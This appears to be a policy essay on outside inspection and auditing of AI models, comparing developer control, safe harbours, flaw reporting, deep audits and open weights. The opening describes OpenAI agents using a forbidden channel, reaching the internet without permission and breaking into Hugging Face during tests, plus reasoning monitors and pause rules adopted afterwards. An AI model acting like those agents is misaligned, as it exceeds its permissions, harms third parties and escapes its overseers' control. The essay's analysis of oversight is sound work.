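In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent communicating through a channel it was not supposed to use, and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not see the significance of this. They fixed part of the problem, and the tests resumed. The case resembles Fiat Chrysler's more than Hospira's, because OpenAI had evidence of a weakness but may not have understood how much harm could follow.

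OpenAI also had a tool that might have prevented the attack. The company was already monitoring its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though METR did not check this estimate. If the estimate is right, the company's main failure was that it didn't use a safeguard it had largely built.

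The first public warning came from Hugging Face, which had no special access to OpenAI. It found the intrusion in its own systems, reports having cut the agents off on 13 July, and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, a day after one of its own security alerts, and acknowledged its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face needed no one's permission to investigate its own computers, but it could not examine the models. The public had to wait for OpenAI and METR to describe the models' reasoning.

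Independent researchers can also learn a lot from models with public weights. AISI, for example, found without the developers' help that the safeguards on two open models hardly interfered with its tests.

Researchers with ordinary OpenAI accounts would probably not have foreseen the July attack, because they had no access to the main model. OpenAI also found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce the tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but it also means that people who test a product may learn very little about how its model behaves when the developer runs it without those protections.

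It is hard to tell how much the outside findings changed at OpenAI. Since the incident, the company has put its largest planned training run of this type on hold. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. These measures look mainly like responses to the break-in, which OpenAI would have had to deal with even without METR's visit. METR's work did inform OpenAI's report, and its requests led the company to assemble more complete records.

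After MedSec reported flaws in St. Jude's pacemakers, another outside firm checked that the new firmware addressed the flaws. METR's report doesn't provide a similar check on OpenAI's repairs, because the agreement did not cover them.

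## How much inspection AI systems should permit

Few people in this debate want to ban outside inspection of AI. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The disagreement is mainly about who chooses the inspectors, how much they may see, and whether a developer can send them away. Of the five main proposals, the most restrictive lets the developer decide all three, and the most open lets anyone download the weights.

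### Leaving access to the developer

A developer that controls all access decides who may test its model, for how long and on what terms. Most inspection of hosted models already works this way. Developers want to keep that control for three main reasons.

One reason to limit inspection of AI systems is the risk of misuse. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. Terms of service that forbid customers from seeking dangerous answers serve a similar purpose, because they let the company close an account without first proving what its owner intended.

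Developers also worry about copying. Anthropic keeps commercially sensitive information private, including details of its computing power and training. A competitor could use such details to catch up, or could train its own model on a large collection of another model's answers.

The third reason is that someone could steal a model's weights and run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two leading developers.

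These reasons justify different restrictions. The risk of theft justifies keeping weights on well-guarded computers, but a researcher with an ordinary account has no access to the weights. The risk of copying justifies limiting how many answers one customer can collect, but studying a flaw usually takes far fewer answers than training a model. Misuse is harder to deal with, because a researcher testing whether a model will help with a crime has to make much the same request as a criminal.

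The device record gives this position some support. Fiat Chrysler learned of the flaw in its radios from a private test, and BIOTRONIK had prevented its home monitors from controlling implants before any outsider examined the monitors. But Hospira would not check its other pumps, and GM took almost five years to protect its cars while the public didn't know which company was responsible. Makers could often find or limit flaws themselves, but were much less reliable at acting quickly without outside scrutiny.

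In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He was responding to a warning from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Karpf agrees with the warning, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A developer could reply that a disaster involving its model would ruin it. That risk gives the developer a good reason to prevent disasters that people would trace to it, but a weaker reason to prevent crimes whose victims never learn which model the criminal used.

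### Protecting researchers who act in good faith

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue people for good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). The technical safe harbour addresses the obstacle that the Copyright Office said it could not remove, because the promise binds the company that controls the service.

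Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of the seven leading developers surveyed for the proposal offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The protection companies did promise mostly covered traditional security work, such as finding a way into someone else's account, and left out research on harmful or biased answers. Several of the researchers wrote in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether somebody had acted in good faith. OpenAI and Cohere went further than the others, and OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety in response to an early draft of the proposal. These policies date from early 2024 and may have changed since.

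More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting the idea. The evidence that company rules were holding back research was fairly thin, though. Longpre and colleagues relied largely on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They described people who chose milder topics to avoid trouble, people who shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, and researchers who lost accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Nobody knows how many studies never happened as a result, but Jerome Radcliffe similarly left his insulin pump's firmware alone because he feared legal trouble.

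In return, researchers would have to obey the law, follow the company's policy on reporting flaws, protect people's privacy, and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. Their compliance would be judged afterwards. The US copyright exemption for security research has similar conditions and is not known to have led to any attacks.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also favoured safe harbours for outside evaluators. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report, which followed a principle of "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill. Its support isn't entirely independent, because Bommasani had also worked on the 2024 proposal.

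One objection to protecting researchers is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that only people who follow the rules would be protected, so a company could still act against everyone else. This works well for lawsuits, since a company can take months to decide whether to sue, but a company has to decide quickly whether to block an account that someone might be using to prepare an attack.

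Suppose 1,000 accounts a month send requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack, and 20 of them belong to researchers (both figures are invented). If the company waits until it is sure about each account before suspending it, the other 980 have more time to continue. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, so that the company could exempt only those 20 accounts from suspension. But somebody would again have to decide who counts as a researcher, and a patient working alone, as Radcliffe was, might not qualify. Their other suggestion, a transparent way to appeal a suspension, would help such people more.

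Brundage and colleagues add that a safe harbour should not create a gap in which neither the developer nor the tester is liable for harm. With that condition, the case for protecting research through ordinary accounts is strong. Developers give up little secrecy, since the researchers see only what customers can already see. For the same reason, such research can't reveal much about hidden triggers or about models that a company uses only internally.

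### Sending one report to many developers

A researcher who finds a flaw still has to work out whom to tell. Some flaws affect many models at once, including competitors' models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The reporting forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know about the existing options, and some flaws were posted on social media instead.

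FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting system designed to fix this. It has six required questions, and the answers to the first few determine which others appear. It then produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format. The reporter can download the report and handle it privately, or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. FLARE-AI also has guidance for material that is illegal to possess, which only one of the 12 existing systems provided.

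Forty-nine people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave feedback on the design of the flaw-reporting form in the summer of 2025. During these sessions, security researchers used the form to report real flaws they had already found, and the team changed it in response to the feedback. The sessions tested whether people could use the form, but could not show whether developers repair flaws faster when they receive reports this way.

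Medical devices offer a good reason to share reports, since several of Hospira's pumps had the same flawed software and other companies sold Contec's monitors under their own names.

But every additional recipient could leak the report before a repair is ready. If each has a 2% chance of doing so (an invented figure), the chance of a leak with ten recipients is about 18%. The early leak about PHP shows that this risk is realistic. Telling only one developer, however, leaves the others' users exposed, and attackers may find the same flaw in any of the models. A sensible compromise is to send the details only to developers whose models have the flaw, and to give public databases a general description until those developers have had time to act. FLARE-AI allows this because the reporter chooses the recipients.

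Easier reporting may also bring more bad reports, which have already overwhelmed some open-source projects. A standard format helps a company sort them, but somebody still has to check whether each flaw is real.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended a related system for reporting harm that occurs after release. It would resemble the FDA's reporting system for medical devices and would probably have the same weakness, since people can report only harm they recognise.

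### Giving auditors deep access

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check what developers say about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a developer with a well-protected public product can also have a much riskier internal model, and can change a filter the day after a test. The attack on Hugging Face supports this approach, because an audit of ChatGPT would probably have missed the unreleased model responsible for most of the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same argument, though Apollo hopes to do this work itself.

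The proposal has four levels of assurance, which describe how confident the public can be in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months, testing one system from outside with some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate | Months, with some access to the model's workings, internal records and staff | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample | About $1 million or more |
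| High | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous, with checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are rough. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as the minimum for advanced AI in general, and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered the two higher levels technically infeasible, but hoped that heavy investment could make them feasible in 2027.

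Auditors could protect secrets by working under controlled conditions, as Michael Barr's team did with Toyota's code. Auditors can also be attacked. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents, in March and May. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

Supporters often compare these audits with financial ones. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* imagines a law requiring Walmart to publish its income when no auditors exist to check the figure. Publication alone would do little to reassure investors. The comparison is partly fair, but accountants agree on how to measure income. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies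 make no standard, verifiable claims about it. An auditor might correctly confirm that a company had followed its safety policy even though the policy didn't work.

Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that more people can argue about what it means. Publishing it would be better where that is safe. But developers will not publish everything, and some evidence will realistically get either a confidential audit or no outside scrutiny. Her objection is a good reason for auditors to publish their methods and reasoning as well as their verdicts.

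### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

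The newsletter writer SE Gyges rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Bank supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic could tell METR to leave. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges considers METR's free use of AI companies' models a valuable payment, and METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, but financial auditors have to avoid such ties because outsiders can't tell whether the ties affected an audit.

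The first results from Anthropic are mixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. The evaluators were evidently still able to disagree with the company in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

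METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers could not check much of its reasoning. As with Toyota's code, the public has to trust experts whose evidence it can't see.

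Outside review can still change what a company publishes. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review.

Brundage and colleagues propose ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Lead auditors would hold no shares in those companies, and people who move between auditing and AI companies would have to wait before taking part in an audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it. Disputes over redactions would go to arbitration. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that the United States created to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of auditors who did poor work.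 A government would approve its standards, and its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries.

Paying auditors is a harder problem. Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were six leading AI companies paying equal amounts would get about 17% of its fees from each, exceeding both limits however honest it was. Brundage and colleagues therefore want payment that does not come directly from the audited company, and hoped to see progress on this by the end of 2026. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they would have to follow these rules but could also gain a lot of business.

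Part of the money now on offer for evaluation comes from a company that the evaluators are supposed to check. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluators, and no standard for what they should see or how they should report. Anderson's poor opinion of evaluators paid by a product's maker is another reason for concern.

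A legal requirement would answer part of Gyges's objection, because a company could not dismiss auditors whom the law required it to accept. In November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that would include testing and auditing as well as embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The effect of such a law would depend on who appoints the auditors and who controls the redactions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's framework for describing how federal rules would override others much more fully than it described the institutions that would assess AI companies. The Institute found that most of what would make the system work did not yet exist.

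### Publishing the weights

Under the most open proposal, developers would let anyone download a model's weights. Researchers would then avoid the choice that Longpre and colleagues describe between studying the models that millions of people use and getting the deep access that rigorous work needs.

The records of OpenBSD and open-source insulin dosing are somewhat encouraging for openness, but neither technology gives its users a new ability to harm strangers. A capable AI model can give them that ability, and nobody can reverse its release.

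A delay of even a few months is useful if defenders spend it repairing flaws, even if open models soon catch up with closed ones, as supporters of publication can argue. Publication is easier to justify for a model that is no more dangerous than those already available, and Moonshot used roughly this test for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Publishing the weights would also leave out much of what an inspector needs, including the company's records and the filters, instructions and software connections added to the model in a commercial assistant. For the most capable models, auditors with access to all of this could learn more than the public would from the weights, at much less risk.

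### One flaw under three sets of rules

Suppose a widely used assistant has a flaw that rarely appears but can badly harm people when it does, and its developer doesn't know about it. The table shows what happens to the flaw under developer control, under a safe harbour, and under audits of the kind that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| | Developer controls access | Safe harbour | Required audits |
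|---|---|---|---|
| Who could find it? | Staff and invited testers | Anyone with an account who follows the rules | Staff and auditors with deep access |
| Who would learn of it? | The developer, and others if it chooses | The developer first, then the public after a delay | The company's board, sometimes a regulator, and the public in summary |
| What could force a repair? | The developer's own interests, or harm that people trace to it | The prospect of publication | A critical report, or the loss of a certificate that customers require |

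Some invented figures show how the chances of finding it could differ. Say that 300 outside researchers would like to test the assistant, and that each has a 1% chance of finding the flaw within a year. If the developer invites ten of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If a safe harbour brings in all 300, it is about 95%. Now say that six auditors with deep access each have a 20% chance. Together they have a chance of about 74%. (These figures assume that people search independently. In practice they share methods and overlook the same things, so the chances would be lower, probably most of all for the large group.)

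Whether six auditors or 300 researchers with ordinary accounts are more likely to find a flaw depends on the flaw. If it exists only in a version that the company uses internally, the researchers can't find it, while the auditors may be as likely to find it as a flaw in the public version. But if it affects only people with an unusual medical condition, the auditors may never think to test for it, and one of the researchers may have the condition.

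Finding a flaw does not ensure that the developer repairs it. An invited tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement can only urge the developer to act. A researcher with a safe harbour can set a date for publishing the flaw, which tends to speed up repairs to ordinary software. An auditor could refuse to certify the company, which would matter if hospitals or government departments bought only certified systems. Until buyers require certification, an auditor can press for repairs mainly by disagreeing in public, as far as its contract allows.

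Somebody also has to check the repair, because the developer might just add a filter that blocks the researcher's examples and leave the underlying behaviour in place. The researcher could try new requests but could not see whether the model itself had changed. Auditors could examine the model without its filters and confirm that customers were getting the repaired version.

Outside researchers and auditors could therefore help each other. A researcher might notice a harm, and an auditor might then find its cause, much as road tests led others to investigate Volkswagen's firmware. Auditors would need the freedom to follow up researchers' reports, but METR's agreement with OpenAI limited METR to seven questions.
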